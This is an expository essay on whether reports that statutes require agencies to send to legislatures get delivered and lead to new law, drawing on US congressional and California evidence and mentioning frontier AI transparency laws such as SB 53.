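# Mandated agency reports to legislatures and whether they lead to new law

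## What a mandated report is and how it could lead to a law

A mandated report is a report that a statute requires an agency or other body to send to the legislature. It may be a yearly account of an agency's work, a single study of a problem that legislators do not understand well, or a set of recommendations for new law. Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, traces the first US reporting statutes to the first Congress. Federal agencies and courts now send Congress thousands of these reports a year, according to the Library of Congress (2024). It distinguishes them from committee reports, which congressional committees write themselves.

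Congress receives far more reports than it passes laws, and legislators order many of the reports without intending them to lead to a law. For other reports, legislators either require the authors to recommend what a law should say or hope that better information will persuade their colleagues to act.

That hope matters for the frontier AI transparency laws because the technology changes faster than legislatures usually rewrite statutes. These laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The first reports under SB 53 are due at the start of 2027, so for now the only evidence on whether they will lead to new law is the text of the laws and the record of older mandates.

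### The kinds of report

A legislature orders a report through a reporting clause, the part of a statute that specifies who must write the report, on what, by when and for whom. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) used a keyword search of the laws that the 115th Congress enacted in 2017 and 2018, and found 3,359 reporting requirements. Four acts, two that funded the government and two that authorized defense programs, contained more than half of them. Requirements for a single report were the most common kind. The number of clauses is a poor guide to the number of reports, because a clause that requires an annual report produces many and one that applies only when an official takes some action may produce none.

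The Congressional Research Service sorts reporting requirements into notifications, descriptive reports, plans, and studies or evaluations. It credits the scheme to the political scientist John Johannes, who worked on reporting clauses in the 1970s, and to Mullen's dissertation *Congressional Reporting* (2006). Sorting them slightly differently, by how close the author must come to telling legislators what to do, works better for judging whether a report could lead to a law.

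An activity report is only distantly connected to new legislation, because the agency describes what it did or supplies figures and offers no opinion on the law. For example, a 2018 act on opioids told the Attorney General to report each year for five years on how many suspicious drug orders were flagged and what action followed. Still, Pray (2005), in *Congressional Reporting Requirements*, thinks factual reports are most useful when the raw data alone can show that a law has worked or needs changing.

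Studies are forward-looking, and Congress usually orders each one only once. In 2017 it told an official of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to assess how the agency issues warnings of dangerous weather, and to consult social scientists, media outlets and emergency planners. Some clauses also require the author to recommend legislation or at least say that it is necessary. Under another 2017 act, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs must notify the veterans' committees of both chambers whenever the Secretary concludes from trial programs that the new system for veterans' appeals needs legislative changes.

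In an audit, an outside body judges the program. For Congress, that body is often the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of the legislative branch. Congress sometimes requires both a report from an agency and an audit of that report. For example, a 2018 act gave an administrator 180 days to send the committees a strategy for inspectors of surface transportation security, and then gave GAO 180 days to review the strategy and recommend changes.

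Sunset reviews belong to a different arrangement again. A sunset clause ends a law, agency or duty on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a sunset review is a scheduled evaluation, made before that date, that recommends renewal, change or abolition. Here legislators who ignore the report still face a deadline. (Many reporting clauses also carry an expiry date of their own, like the five-year limit on the Attorney General's reports, but that only stops the reports.)

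Notifications and plans mostly help legislators control what officials do under existing law. For example, the Agriculture Secretary must tell the agriculture committees at least 30 days before closing a Natural Resources Conservation Service field office, which gives members time to object.

### Why legislatures order them

Legislators often lack information that agencies hold, such as data, expert judgments and records of internal deliberation. Richardson points out that the executive is often the only source. Legislators also want to watch what agencies do with the powers and money they receive. According to the Congressional Research Service, a duty to report may restrain officials in advance, because they know that some actions would provoke a response from Congress.

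Legislators also require reports for political reasons, which bear more directly on whether a law follows. Members who disagree about giving the executive a new power can compromise by granting it and requiring reports on its use. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 roughly follows this pattern. Pray describes it as allowing the president to take certain military actions without congressional approval if he promptly reports them.

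A reporting clause can also console legislators who lack the votes for a proposal. Lee Hamilton, a former member of the House, called such clauses "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for them. Officials can also point to a study under way as a reason to put off a decision. Scholars who study how research is used call this "tactical use."

The reason members order a report should affect what one expects of it. If they want to act but lack a fact, they are waiting for the report. If they order it because a bill failed, the majority has already refused once and will probably refuse again unless the findings or an election change some minds.

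Johannes saw mandated reports as a way for Congress to start legislation, not just as a means of delay. His work on them came out of a dispute about whether Congress could start legislation at all. In the early 1970s nearly all commentators treated the president's leadership as natural, and the House Republican leader described Congress as an echo chamber for the executive. In *The President Proposes and Congress Disposes*, Johannes (1974) examined whether, how and when Congress leads. In a conference paper of the same year, *Study and Recommend*, he treated the reporting clause as a technique of legislative initiation. A committee that lacks the staff to work out a policy can still choose the subject and make an agency come back with proposals. On this view, a law that later arrives under the president's name may have begun with Congress.

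Whatever the motive, ordering a report takes a legislator very little effort, since the agency does the work. Pray cites an estimate that by 1990 Congress was requiring about 3,000 reports a year at a cost of $350 million. Between 1980 and 1998 it passed five acts to eliminate unneeded reports. In the two years after the last of these acts, it imposed more than 250 new requirements, many of which restored reports it had just abolished. Any single report therefore competes with many others for the same readers.

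### From mandate to law

The direct route from a mandated report to a law has five steps. The agency writes the report and delivers it. Someone with power over bills, such as a committee chair or a senior staff member, reads it and turns it into a bill or an amendment, and the legislature passes it.

Each step depends on the one before, so the probability that all of them happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

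| Step | Invented chance, given the step before | Cases left out of 1,000 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| The agency writes an adequate report | 0.9 | 900 |
| It delivers the report in time to matter | 0.8 | 720 |
| Someone with power over bills reads it | 0.3 | 216 |
| That person turns it into a bill | 0.4 | 86 |
| The legislature passes the bill | 0.2 | 17 |

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.017$$

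Fewer than 2 mandates in 100 end in a law, although none of the five chances looks very low. If the legislature adopted a device that made every agency deliver on time, the chance at that step would rise from 0.8 to 1, which would multiply the number of laws by 1.25, from 17 to about 22. In general, raising the chance at one step from *p* to *q* multiplies the final result by *q*/*p*, so a device that works on a single step can multiply it by at most 1/*p*. Doubling the chance that the right person reads the report, from 0.3 to 0.6, would give about 35 laws, even with no change in delivery.

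Even the gain from 17 to 22 laws is probably too generous, because it assumes that the reports which used to go missing are as good and as welcome as those that arrived anyway. If only a tenth of those 180 extra reports were read, the total would be 19. A measure that improves two steps at once would produce more laws. For example, if a committee had to take up each report, and this raised the chance of reading to 0.5 and of drafting to 0.6, the total would be 43.

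Congress has long been poorly equipped to replace these invented numbers with real ones. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) reported that Congress did not adequately record which reports it had received, and that nobody followed up on late reports or monitored what happened to reports after they arrived. About 25 years later, Mullen found little evidence that management had improved, and no institutional process for committees to give agencies feedback on the reports.

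The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, directs committees to study all pertinent reports that agencies submit. But in 1988 a House task force under Hamilton judged many reports on foreign aid "too voluminous to be read". If the clause requiring a report names only "Congress" as the recipient, the presiding officers generally refer the report to one committee in each chamber, and other interested committees may never see it.

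The early steps sometimes work. Congress passed the Sudan Peace Act in October 2002, the State Department sent the required report, and a House subcommittee held a hearing to review it in May 2003. A hearing is evidence that somebody with influence paid attention, but it is still two steps short of a law.

### Instrumental and conceptual use

The five steps describe only one way a report can matter. Scholars call it instrumental use, which means using the report to make a specific decision, such as introducing or amending a bill. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent much of her career studying how officials use research, argued that instrumental use is less common than conceptual use, in which a report changes how legislators understand a problem but doesn't lead to a decision that an observer could trace to it. Conaway, writing about Weiss's 1977 article, quotes her view that officials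 "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) described seven ways of thinking about the use of research. She hoped that social scientists who understood them would be less disappointed with their influence.

Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, make the same criticism of the linear model, in which a decision maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. The chain from mandate to law is a linear model of this kind. It is useful for showing where a report can get stuck, but people may still have learned something from a report that stops at the third or fourth step.

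A claim of conceptual use needs its own evidence, even when a report has no visible effects. Weiss's later evidence from Congress counts against assuming that such reports have invisible ones. For *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989), Weiss interviewed committee staff and found that they knew of a good deal of analysis and used it primarily for political advantage, although they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. She saw little sign that they used it to rethink what a problem was. Perhaps staff absorb ideas slowly and forget where they came from, in which case interviews would miss the effect.

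### What it means to say that a report prompted a law

The obvious measure is an enactment rate, the share of recommendations to a legislature that become law within a stated period. This measure fits what Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder*, calls the product view of research use, which looks for cases where a single study leads someone to a particular decision. To compare two rates, a reader has to know how long each researcher waited for recommendations to become law and whether each counted a bill that adopted half of a recommendation as a success.

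A high enactment rate can overstate the effect of reports, because some of the laws would have passed anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 recommendations become law within four years, compared with 25 of every 100 similar proposals that have no report behind them. The reports then account for only 5 of the 30 laws.

The hard part is finding similar proposals that had no report behind them. Legislators tend to order reports on subjects where they already mean to act, so the proposals without reports are often ones that drew little interest, and the comparison makes reports look more effective than they are. Agencies can also raise their enactment rates by recommending what they expect the legislature to accept. An agency that proposes only technical corrections can have a very high rate, while one that recommends replacing the whole statute may fail for ten years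 and still turn out to have set the terms of the debate. In the second case, the enactment rate understates the report's influence because it doesn't count conceptual use.

People have long disagreed about who starts a law. Johannes collected published estimates of the share of laws that Congress itself had initiated, and they ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Several people can contribute to the start of a law, and he warned against dividing initiatives too neatly between the president and Congress. The same caution applies when a report repeats a proposal that an interest group has made for years, and the proposal then appears in a bill whose sponsor already had the idea.

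Researchers can reduce the uncertainty somewhat by checking whether a bill borrows the wording of a recommendation that nobody had made before, or by asking the staff who drafted the bill, though staff have reasons to cite a respectable source. The selection problem is least severe when legislators did not choose the report's timing or subject, for example because every agency is reviewed in turn on a fixed schedule.

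## Whether the reports are delivered, and what deadlines do

Most of the reports that California law requires do not appear in the only system that tracks them across the state government. In February 2024 the news organization CalMatters checked the records of the Office of Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for the legislature, for the 1,118 reports due over the previous year. More than 70 percent had no filing on record, and agencies had filed about half of the rest late. In December CalMatters ran a similar count on the 867 reports due between 1 January and 9 December 2024. Agencies had not filed 84 percent of them with the office. They had filed 68 late and 70 on time, or 8 percent of those due.

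Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but had not filed them properly, and nobody knows how many of the missing reports fall into this group. Both counts also show only what had been filed by a certain date, so a report that was due in the first week of December and nearly finished counts the same as one that nobody had started. The rise from 70 to 84 percent could mean that agencies got worse at writing reports, or only at filing them.

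Even if half of the 729 missing reports had merely been misfiled and had reached somebody in the legislature, legislators would still have gone without about 365 reports, or 42 percent of those due. If only 40 percent of reports arrive in time to matter, making every agency punctual could multiply the number of resulting laws by at most 2.5.

### Late reports and the bills they missed

The effect of a late report on a bill is fairly clear in one California case. A 2016 law by Assemblymember Tom Lackey exempted some agricultural vehicles from inspection and required the California Highway Patrol to report on the results by 1 January 2022. The Highway Patrol finished the report in October 2021, but legislators did not receive it until August 2022, one day after they had passed Lackey's bill to renew the exemption. Lackey told CalMatters that the report could have changed the bill, and that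 he would probably have to return to the subject a third time because the renewed exemption has a sunset clause. The dates support his guess about the bill, and they show that the agency's delay came after the report was written. Asked about delays, the Highway Patrol said that reports sometimes need more review and analysis.

A late report can also matter very little. California's Voter's Choice Act of 2016 lets counties mail a ballot to every voter and open voting centers that any county resident can use. The Secretary of State had to report within six months of each election on how it went in the counties that opted in. The reports on the 15 counties that used the system in 2020 did not arrive until 2022, a delay that a deputy blamed on a staff shortage. By then the legislature had made the biggest decision on the subject without them, passing a law to mail ballots to all voters statewide.

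### California's filing rules

Under section 9795 of California's Government Code, an agency must file each report electronically with the Legislative Counsel, the Assembly's Chief Clerk and the Senate's Secretary. It must also post the report on its website and send every member of the relevant house a summary of no more than one page. Members get the full report only if they ask for it. The secretary or clerk records the report's arrival in the journal of the house. Filing now takes only three emails, to addresses listed on the California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Filing Reports* page, although the Senate still required a printed copy when CalMatters made its counts. The section sets no penalty for filing late or not at all.

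Section 10242.5 requires the Legislative Counsel to keep a public list of required reports, with the agency, subject, due date and filing date of each. The first reports under SB 53, due at the start of 2027, belong on it. The list is a poor way to catch late agencies. The office told CalMatters that it removes a report a year after the original due date, even if the agency filed it late, unless the report is a recurring one. A one-time study that is more than a year late therefore no longer appears on the list. The office also said that it did not know what percentage of reports agencies file. Some legislators and their staff told CalMatters that they seldom use the website and instead ask committees or agencies directly.

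California also tries to stop reporting duties from piling up. Assembly Bill 1585 (2010) added section 10231.5, under which a bill that orders a state agency to report must include a clause ending the duty within four years. If the report is due every four years or less often, the four years run from a due date. A typical clause, quoted in a California Globe article on the rule, repeals its own section on 1 January 2027.

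California's reporting duties do not always expire automatically. Under section 10231.5, the Legislative Counsel includes the repeal clause by default when drafting a bill, but leaves it out if the person who requested the bill says so. Legislators can also override the rule in the statute. For example, section 4216.23 begins "Notwithstanding Section 10231.5" and requires a state board to report every year on its activities and recommendations, with no end date. The rule applies to new bills, so it did not affect duties that were already in force.

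The repeal clauses get rid of unwanted reports, but they also reward agencies for stalling on reports that somebody still wants. When the California Law Revision Commission looked for obsolete reporting duties to repeal, it reasoned that a missed deadline does not make a duty obsolete, because the agency still owes the report. Under a four-year repeal clause, an agency that waits long enough probably owes nothing.

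AB 733 (2025) would have required agencies each April to list every report they had not yet submitted, explain any that were overdue and add a plan with a timeline and benchmarks for each. The clerks would have forwarded these lists to the budget committees of both houses. The committees could then have called officials in to explain, and the legislature could have withheld money from the agency.

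The legislature can already withhold money from an agency, as the bill's findings noted, so the bill would mainly have given the budget committees better information and a yearly occasion to use it. It covered only reports addressed to the members of a house generally, and apparently only those required by provisions that took effect in 2026 or later, which would have left out many of the reports CalMatters counted. Agencies could also have been late in sending the yearly list. Still, the bill would have identified late agencies to the people who set their budgets, which no California rule now does.

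The Assembly referred AB 733 to a committee in March 2025, but the bill's official history shows no hearing. The bill died on 31 January 2026 under a rule in the state constitution that ends bills from the first year of a session if they have not passed their first house by that date. The legislature's deadlines for agency reports have no such consequence.

### Where the time goes

Congress had a similar problem decades earlier. For fiscal year 1979, GAO compared the due dates of 1,132 reports with the dates on which the Clerk of the House recorded their arrival. Half were more than 180 days late, and only 22 percent were in the earliest category, which included reports up to 30 days late. The figures have a similar weakness to the California counts, because agencies sent some reports directly to committees without the Clerk's knowledge. GAO's table also has no separate category for reports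 that never arrived.

GAO put some of the blame on Congress for setting vague deadlines, such as "whenever appropriate" or "from time to time". Under a general statute, annual reports with no set date are due at the start of each session of Congress, but GAO did not know whether agencies complied. Its main proposal was a central system for logging reports, warning agencies and following up on late ones. The House, the Senate and the White House's Office of Management and Budget all agreed that Congress needed such a system. But the budget office said it should not routinely monitor whether agencies kept to their schedules, and the Secretary of the Senate's office said this was up to the committees.

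Explaining the lateness requires following individual reports through an agency, as GAO's *HCFA Research* (1988) did at the Health Care Financing Administration. That agency then ran Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. Of 28 reports that Congress had ordered and were due, the agency had delivered two on time and six between nine months and more than five years late. It had yet to deliver the other 20. GAO broke the work into stages and calculated the median time each took.

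| Stage | Mandates before 1983 (median years) | Mandates from 1983 on (median years) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, from the mandate to the start of the study | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Carrying out the study | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Reviewing and revising the report to Congress | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The agency had halved its planning time, but review took up some of the time saved. The 1.7-year figure is based on only nine studies, and it is an underestimate because several reports were still in review when GAO calculated it.

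The medians for the three stages after 1983 total roughly five years, although adding medians gives only an approximation. Congress had allowed slightly less than two years on average. Finding and hiring outside researchers alone took about nine months. Legislators therefore made some of the lateness almost certain when they wrote the mandates. If even a diligent agency cannot meet a deadline, missing it is not evidence of whether the agency tried.

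The largest delays came from review by officials in the agency, its parent department and the Office of Management and Budget, some of whom had policies to protect. These officials also cut a report on private insurance that supplements Medicare from 240 pages to 29. They removed material comparing what insurers paid out in benefits with what they collected in premiums, although hearings had made clear that the congressional committee especially wanted it. Staff at the research office told GAO that they were not allowed to send early drafts to Congress.

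A single case suggests that legislators can get a finished report out of an agency if they are willing to use their powers. Congress had ordered a yearly report on Medicare's new system for paying hospitals, and the first was due on 31 December 1984. The department released it in November 1985, after a Senate committee issued a subpoena, though ten months was not a long delay by the department's standards.

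In August 1987 the parent department's chief of staff gave reviewers two weeks to comment on a report and said he would disregard late comments, so that slow reviewers could no longer delay it. GAO had finished its fieldwork too early to measure the results. Some staff worried, with some reason, that the hurry would hurt the quality of the research. GAO had already found that shortcuts in hiring researchers saved time but caused some technical problems. It rated only four of the nine mandated studies it assessed as moderate or high in technical adequacy, though many of the faults had nothing to do with haste.

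### Publishing what agencies deliver

Congress has more recently tried to make the reports public through the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, which passed in late 2022. *Revealing the Lost World of Government Reports*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight about an early version of the bill, described congressional staff phoning agencies for reports only a few months old. The act requires many federal agencies to give the Government Publishing Office (GPO) an electronic copy of each report after they send it to Congress. GPO announced in 2026 that its website had more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, twice as many as 18 months before.

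A thousand reports is a small number if Congress orders several thousand a year. The Congressional Data Coalition's July 2026 audit, *Who is complying with the CMRA?*, tried to measure the gap between the reports required and those on the GPO site. Dave Zvenyach, a government technology specialist, extracted 3,297 reporting duties from a 476-page list that the Clerk of the House publishes and tried to match them with 1,057 reports on the site. The two sets of records share no identification number, and matching them by the statutes they cited worked for only 22 percent of the reports. Zvenyach then had a language model propose the duty that each report fulfilled and checked the proposals against citations, wording and agency names, which raised the share to 62 percent. The matched reports covered 266 duties, or 8 percent of the Clerk's list.

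An accompanying article, the Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*, gives a higher figure of just under a third, calculated by dividing the number of reports by the number of duties. But an agency that files the same annual report three times has met only one duty, so 8 percent is the better estimate of how much of the list the site covers.

The match rate is not a good estimate of how many agencies obey the law. Agencies began depositing reports only in October 2023, and some duties on the list have probably not come due since. The law also exempts certain reports to committees, and the matching surely missed some pairs. Zvenyach found that most of the duties the law plausibly covers have no report on the site, whether the law is read strictly or loosely. That seems right, but he also warned that errors in reading the documents can easily be mistaken for findings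 about compliance. His software at first skipped six pages printed in a different orientation, which contained every duty of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Clerk's list has gaps too. It leaves out reports that the law addresses only to committees, and 37 percent of the reports on the GPO site did not match any entry on it. Congress still has no complete list of the reports it has ordered. Since agencies send reports to Congress before they deposit them, a report missing from the site may be in a committee's files.

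### What a deadline does when nothing follows

Research on statutory deadlines mostly concerns regulations and other agency actions, not reports. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) noted that deadlines were extremely common but that even basic statistics about them were lacking. They began to fill that gap with a theory of deadlines, a review of the case law and an empirical analysis, looking at, among other things, how long agency actions took and how much the public took part in them.

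According to a later count reported in *Compelling Compliance* (2024), a law review article, federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those in the data. The article opens with the REAL ID Act of 2005, which required federal agencies to stop accepting driver's licenses that didn't meet new standards. Enforcement was due to begin in May 2025, 17 years after the original deadline.

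These figures for regulations are only a rough guide to reports. A regulation usually takes more work than a report, which should make it later. But people harmed by a late regulation can sometimes sue to compel the agency to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that federal law allows such suits for certain specific actions, and that Congress can also write penalties for lateness into a statute. A late report usually harms the legislature itself, and it is hard to think of a private person who could show much harm.

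Congress sometimes attaches a harsher consequence, called a "hammer provision," to regulatory deadlines. If the agency misses its date, a rule it may dislike takes effect. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, counts these provisions among the common constraints on agencies. Congress cannot do quite the same with a study, because it cannot declare that an unwritten report has reached a conclusion. It could instead make the agency lose something, such as money or an expiring power.

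Politics between the agency and the legislature probably matters too. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) notes that agencies regularly miss statutory deadlines and looks for political and administrative conditions that explain the timing. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress is more likely to impose deadlines on rulemaking when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. It also predicts that deadlines are more effective then, because the two branches want the same thing. If that holds for reports, deadlines are least effective when legislators distrust the executive, and that distrust is often why they order a report.

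A deadline with no penalty still has some uses. Agencies met nearly half of the deadlines between 1995 and 2014, although nobody knows how many of those actions they would have taken just as soon without one. Specific due dates also let outsiders, such as GAO and CalMatters, count how often agencies were late.

A spokesman for California's governor told CalMatters that departments can give priority to a report when legislative staff signal that they need it urgently for a decision. This implies that departments don't treat the date in the statute as such a signal. If so, legislators would do better to set the due date a few months before a decision they know is coming, such as the renewal of an expiring law, and have someone call the agency as the date approaches. The Highway Patrol's report was due seven months before the vote, which should have been enough time. But as far as the public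 account shows, nobody in the legislature got hold of the report during the ten months it sat finished.

### Whether fewer reports would help

Agencies can fairly reply that legislatures order too many reports and never cancel the useless ones. The California governor's office answered the December 2024 count by offering to work with the legislature to "streamline reporting requirements". The long list of reports that AB 1585 struck from the public record in 2010 lends the complaint some support. It included a quarterly count of licensed smog-test stations by district, which the legislature had ordered in a 1990 budget, and a monthly tally of appeals from prisoners and parolees.

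But the same list included a report that the Attorney General owed the legislature in 2002. It was supposed to propose a procedure for people barred from owning guns to dispose of them legally, and the exact changes to the firearms statutes that this would require. Few mandated reports come closer to a bill. The list does not show whether the Attorney General delivered it. A report's age alone is a bad test of whether it is useless, since the agency may never have written it.

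Congress has repeatedly tried to reduce the number of reports it requires. Its acts of 1960 and 1965 eliminated 48 reporting requirements between them, according to GAO, and an act of 1980 eliminated 53 more, about 2 percent of the 2,680 then in force. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 went much further. It set the requirements for a long list of recurring reports to expire after four years, except for those Congress chose to exempt. Under the Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024, agencies now use their budget requests to list the reports they consider outdated or duplicative, according to the Congressional Data Coalition. Agencies know best which reports waste their time, but they also have an incentive to list the ones that embarrass them.

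California's experience suggests that expiry clauses do not keep the number of reports small. In 2024, fourteen years after the legislature adopted the four-year rule, more than 1,200 reports were due. That total combines the 867 already due with the 344 that CalMatters found were still to come in the last three weeks of December. There might have been even more without the rule.

Nobody in this debate seems to have measured whether legislators read reports more carefully when they receive fewer. They plausibly would, and agencies short of staff, like the California office that reported on the 2020 election, would plausibly deliver more reports on time if fewer were required. Requiring fewer reports would do much less to speed up one that is finished and waiting for approval. The Medicare reports were on subjects that Congress cared about, and the worst delays came after the researchers had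 finished.

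## What legislators do with reports: committees, hearings and follow-up

When an agency's report reaches the California Assembly, the Chief Clerk logs it and sends it to a committee. The California Legislature's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) has 61 entries for July 2026. One is for a report about research at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography on early warnings of coastal landslides. It lists only the report's title, the 2023 act that ordered it, the date (July 10), the sender (the University of California) and the committee that received it (Higher Education).

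This looks like the wrong committee for landslide warnings. A fire prevention report dated the same day went to the Assembly's Emergency Management committee, whose members presumably have more use for such warnings than members who deal with student housing and campus hazing. The clerk's office often seems to sort reports by who wrote them. The Department of Water Resources' report on a fund for extending the life of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant went to Water, Parks, and Wildlife, although the Assembly also has a committee on utilities and energy. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which will write SB 53's report on serious AI incidents, had one report on the July list, and it went to Emergency Management.

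An entry doesn't oblige the committee to do anything. It doesn't include a date for a hearing or a reply, or the name of a member or staffer who has to read the report. A bill also starts with referral to a committee, but its sponsor wants a hearing and will keep asking for one. A report has an advocate like that only if the legislator who ordered it is still in office and interested.

The committees also get a lot of these reports. Higher Education received 13 in July, including two on vending machines that sell wellness products on campus, one from each of the state's university systems. A report on a fund for harbors and boats reached Water, Parks, and Wildlife on July 29 and covered fiscal years that had ended in 2022 and 2023. Committee staff are probably sensible to skim most of these reports, but they may also skim one that should have led to a bill. A legislature can make this a little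 less likely by naming the recipients in the reporting clause, as New York's RAISE Act does with committee chairs, so that someone knows the report is theirs.

### Oversight reports and later bills

Some of the most direct evidence that reports lead to bills comes from reports that Congress writes itself. Theriault's *The Legislative Effectiveness of Congressional Oversight Reports* compared the topics of reports that the House and Senate oversight committees issued from 1999 to 2020 with the topics of bills later referred to those committees. It found that reports on a topic "spur" the referral of bills on that topic. Reports by the majority party's staff were more closely connected to later legislative activity than reports by the minority's staff, and this difference was larger in the House than in the Senate.

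Referral of a bill is a modest outcome, because nearly every bill a member introduces goes to a committee and most never come out. Theriault's first finding is about the fourth of the five steps from mandate to law, where somebody turns a report into a bill, and not about whether the bill passes.

Theriault's results apply only partly to agency reports, because oversight committees wrote the reports he studied. Committee members choose the subjects of their reports and already have power over bills, while an agency has to get the attention of legislators who do. The same event could also lead to both a report and bills. After a scandal at an agency, for example, the oversight committee will investigate and members will introduce bills, some of which they would have introduced without the report. A committee may also publish a report to build support for a bill it has already planned. So the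 connection Theriault found is probably stronger than the one a researcher would find for agency reports.

The majority's advantage is probably more relevant to agency reports. The majority controls the agenda more tightly in the House than in the Senate, so we would expect a larger advantage there if a report's success depended on its backers' power. If good information were enough, the gap between the parties probably wouldn't differ between the chambers. An agency report that interests nobody in the majority is likely to fare about as well as a minority report.

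Some minority reports may never have been meant to produce bills. According to *Ulterior Oversight* (2026), a study of when and how the minority issues formal reports, the minority can use them to challenge the majority's account of events and to stay visible. Part of the gap that Theriault found could therefore come from the two parties' different aims for their reports.

### Evaluations in the European Parliament

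The European Parliament offers a closer parallel to agency reporting, because an executive body, the European Commission, is responsible for the evaluations its members receive. These evaluations assess how existing EU laws have worked. Mastenbroek, Zwaan and van Voorst (2016), in *Ex post legislative evaluation in the European Union*, examined 220 of them and found that members had referred to 34, or fewer than one in six, in parliamentary questions.

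Asking a parliamentary question is much easier than passing a law, but it is a fairer test of use in the European Parliament than it would be in the California legislature, because members of the European Parliament cannot formally propose most EU laws and have to press the Commission to do it. The count leaves out members who used an evaluation in a committee debate or while negotiating an amendment. Even if the true share were twice as high, legislators would have made no visible use of about two thirds of the evaluations.

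The researchers note that members work under great time pressure and that executives may have little incentive to produce good evaluations. Little is lost when nobody uses a bad evaluation. Agencies that report on their own programs may also have little incentive to do it well, so a measure that gets legislators to read more reports is less useful if it doesn't also improve the reports.

### The same auditor, two audiences

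The California State Auditor audits state programs when a statute or the budget requires it, or when a legislative committee has approved a request. It addresses most of its recommendations to the agency it audited, but sends those that need a change in the law to the Legislature. This allows a useful comparison between the two audiences, because the same office writes both sets of recommendations to the same standard of evidence.

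Reporters for CBS News' *California lawmakers ignore most state audit warnings, costing billions* went through the recommendations made since 2015 and found that lawmakers had failed to enact about three in four of those that required legislation. More than 300 were outstanding, on over 100 issues and agencies. In a later article, CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings*, the reporters put the share that agencies carry out at about three in four. (The same article also gives a figure of more than 80 percent, so this is a rough number.)

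The later article also reports that more than 60 bills based on audits died in the Legislature, some because legislators disagreed and some because state agencies resisted them. Leaders let others die without a public vote, for example on the "suspense file", a list of costly bills that the appropriations committees decide on all at once. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least a dozen more, arguing in several veto messages that more oversight was unnecessary or that the change would cost too much.

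These counts allow a rough estimate of how many recommendations got into a bill and how many of those became law. If 300 recommendations are three quarters of the total, there were about 400, and lawmakers enacted about 100. If each of the roughly 70 dead or vetoed bills carried one recommendation, 170 recommendations got into a bill, 59 percent of those became law, and 230 never got a bill. If each failed bill carried two, 240 got into a bill, 42 percent of those became law, and 160 never got a bill. The split depends heavily on how many recommendations each failed bill carried, which the published counts don't show. Under either assumption, many recommendations never got into a bill, and many others were in bills that failed.

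The remedy depends on why a recommendation was not enacted. If no one introduced a bill, telling a legislator about the recommendation may be enough. If the bill died on the suspense file, a legislator already knew about the recommendation, and publicity would help only if it changed the leadership's minds. The governor openly gave reasons for his vetoes, and he may sometimes have been right, but vetoed and neglected recommendations count the same in an enactment rate.

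CBS's figure has other weaknesses. It combines recommendations from 2015 with much newer ones that legislators have had little time to consider. It also gives each recommendation the same weight. In 2022 the auditor recommended in a January audit that the Legislature ask voters for at least $7.4 billion in bonds to modernize schools, and in another audit that it define an "unexcused absence" from programs for domestic abusers. In 2021 the auditor recommended abolishing Calbright, an online community college, if it did not improve. The Assembly received a milestone report on Calbright in July 2026, so the college still exists. Lawmakers ignored this recommendation only if Calbright failed to improve, which can't be determined from a count of enacted laws.

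The headline's claim about "costing billions" is also hard to verify. CBS's main example is pandemic fraud in California's unemployment benefits, which cost the state an estimated $20 billion or more after earlier audits had warned of the weakness. Elaine Howle, then State Auditor, made a more careful claim. She told CBS in 2021 that if lawmakers had acted earlier, "there would still be issues, but not as serious".

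### What California requires of agencies

California's Omnibus Audit Accountability Act of 2006 requires agencies to account for audit recommendations they have not carried out. According to the California State Auditor's *Investigations of Improper Activities by State Agencies and Employees*, an audited body must update the auditor 60 days, six months and one year after the audit comes out. If it has not carried out a recommendation after a year, it must tell the auditor and the Legislature why, or when it intends to. The auditor then publishes a list of the unfinished recommendations.

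The California State Auditor's *Recommendations Not Fully Implemented After One Year* (August 2026) makes agencies' unfinished work public by listing, for each audit, the number of outstanding recommendations and their average age. The rows total 97 recommendations across 21 state bodies, from audits issued between June 2022 and June 2025. The list excludes some recommendations that agencies have said they will not carry out. The state's water board has four outstanding, from a July 2022 audit of how slowly it helped failing water systems.

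That audit also recommended that lawmakers require the board to report its timeliness goals, and how well it met them, in its annual reports to the Legislature. The August list has no row for the Legislature. The 2006 act did not require anyone to list unfinished recommendations to lawmakers each year or to explain why lawmakers had not acted on them.

For years Howle filled part of this gap voluntarily. Her office published reports that listed every unresolved recommendation to the Legislature, the policy committee responsible for it and what had happened to any related bill. CBS reported that the series ended in 2022, when Newsom appointed Grant Parks to succeed her, but the California State Auditor's *Recommendations for the Legislature From Audits Issued During 2021 and 2022* (2023) came out under Parks. The office told CBS that it stopped the reports to "optimize the use of auditor resources".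 Its website now lets users search recommendations by policy area and agency, but has no dedicated search for recommendations to the Legislature. When CBS searched the public safety category, it found only two, with dozens missing.

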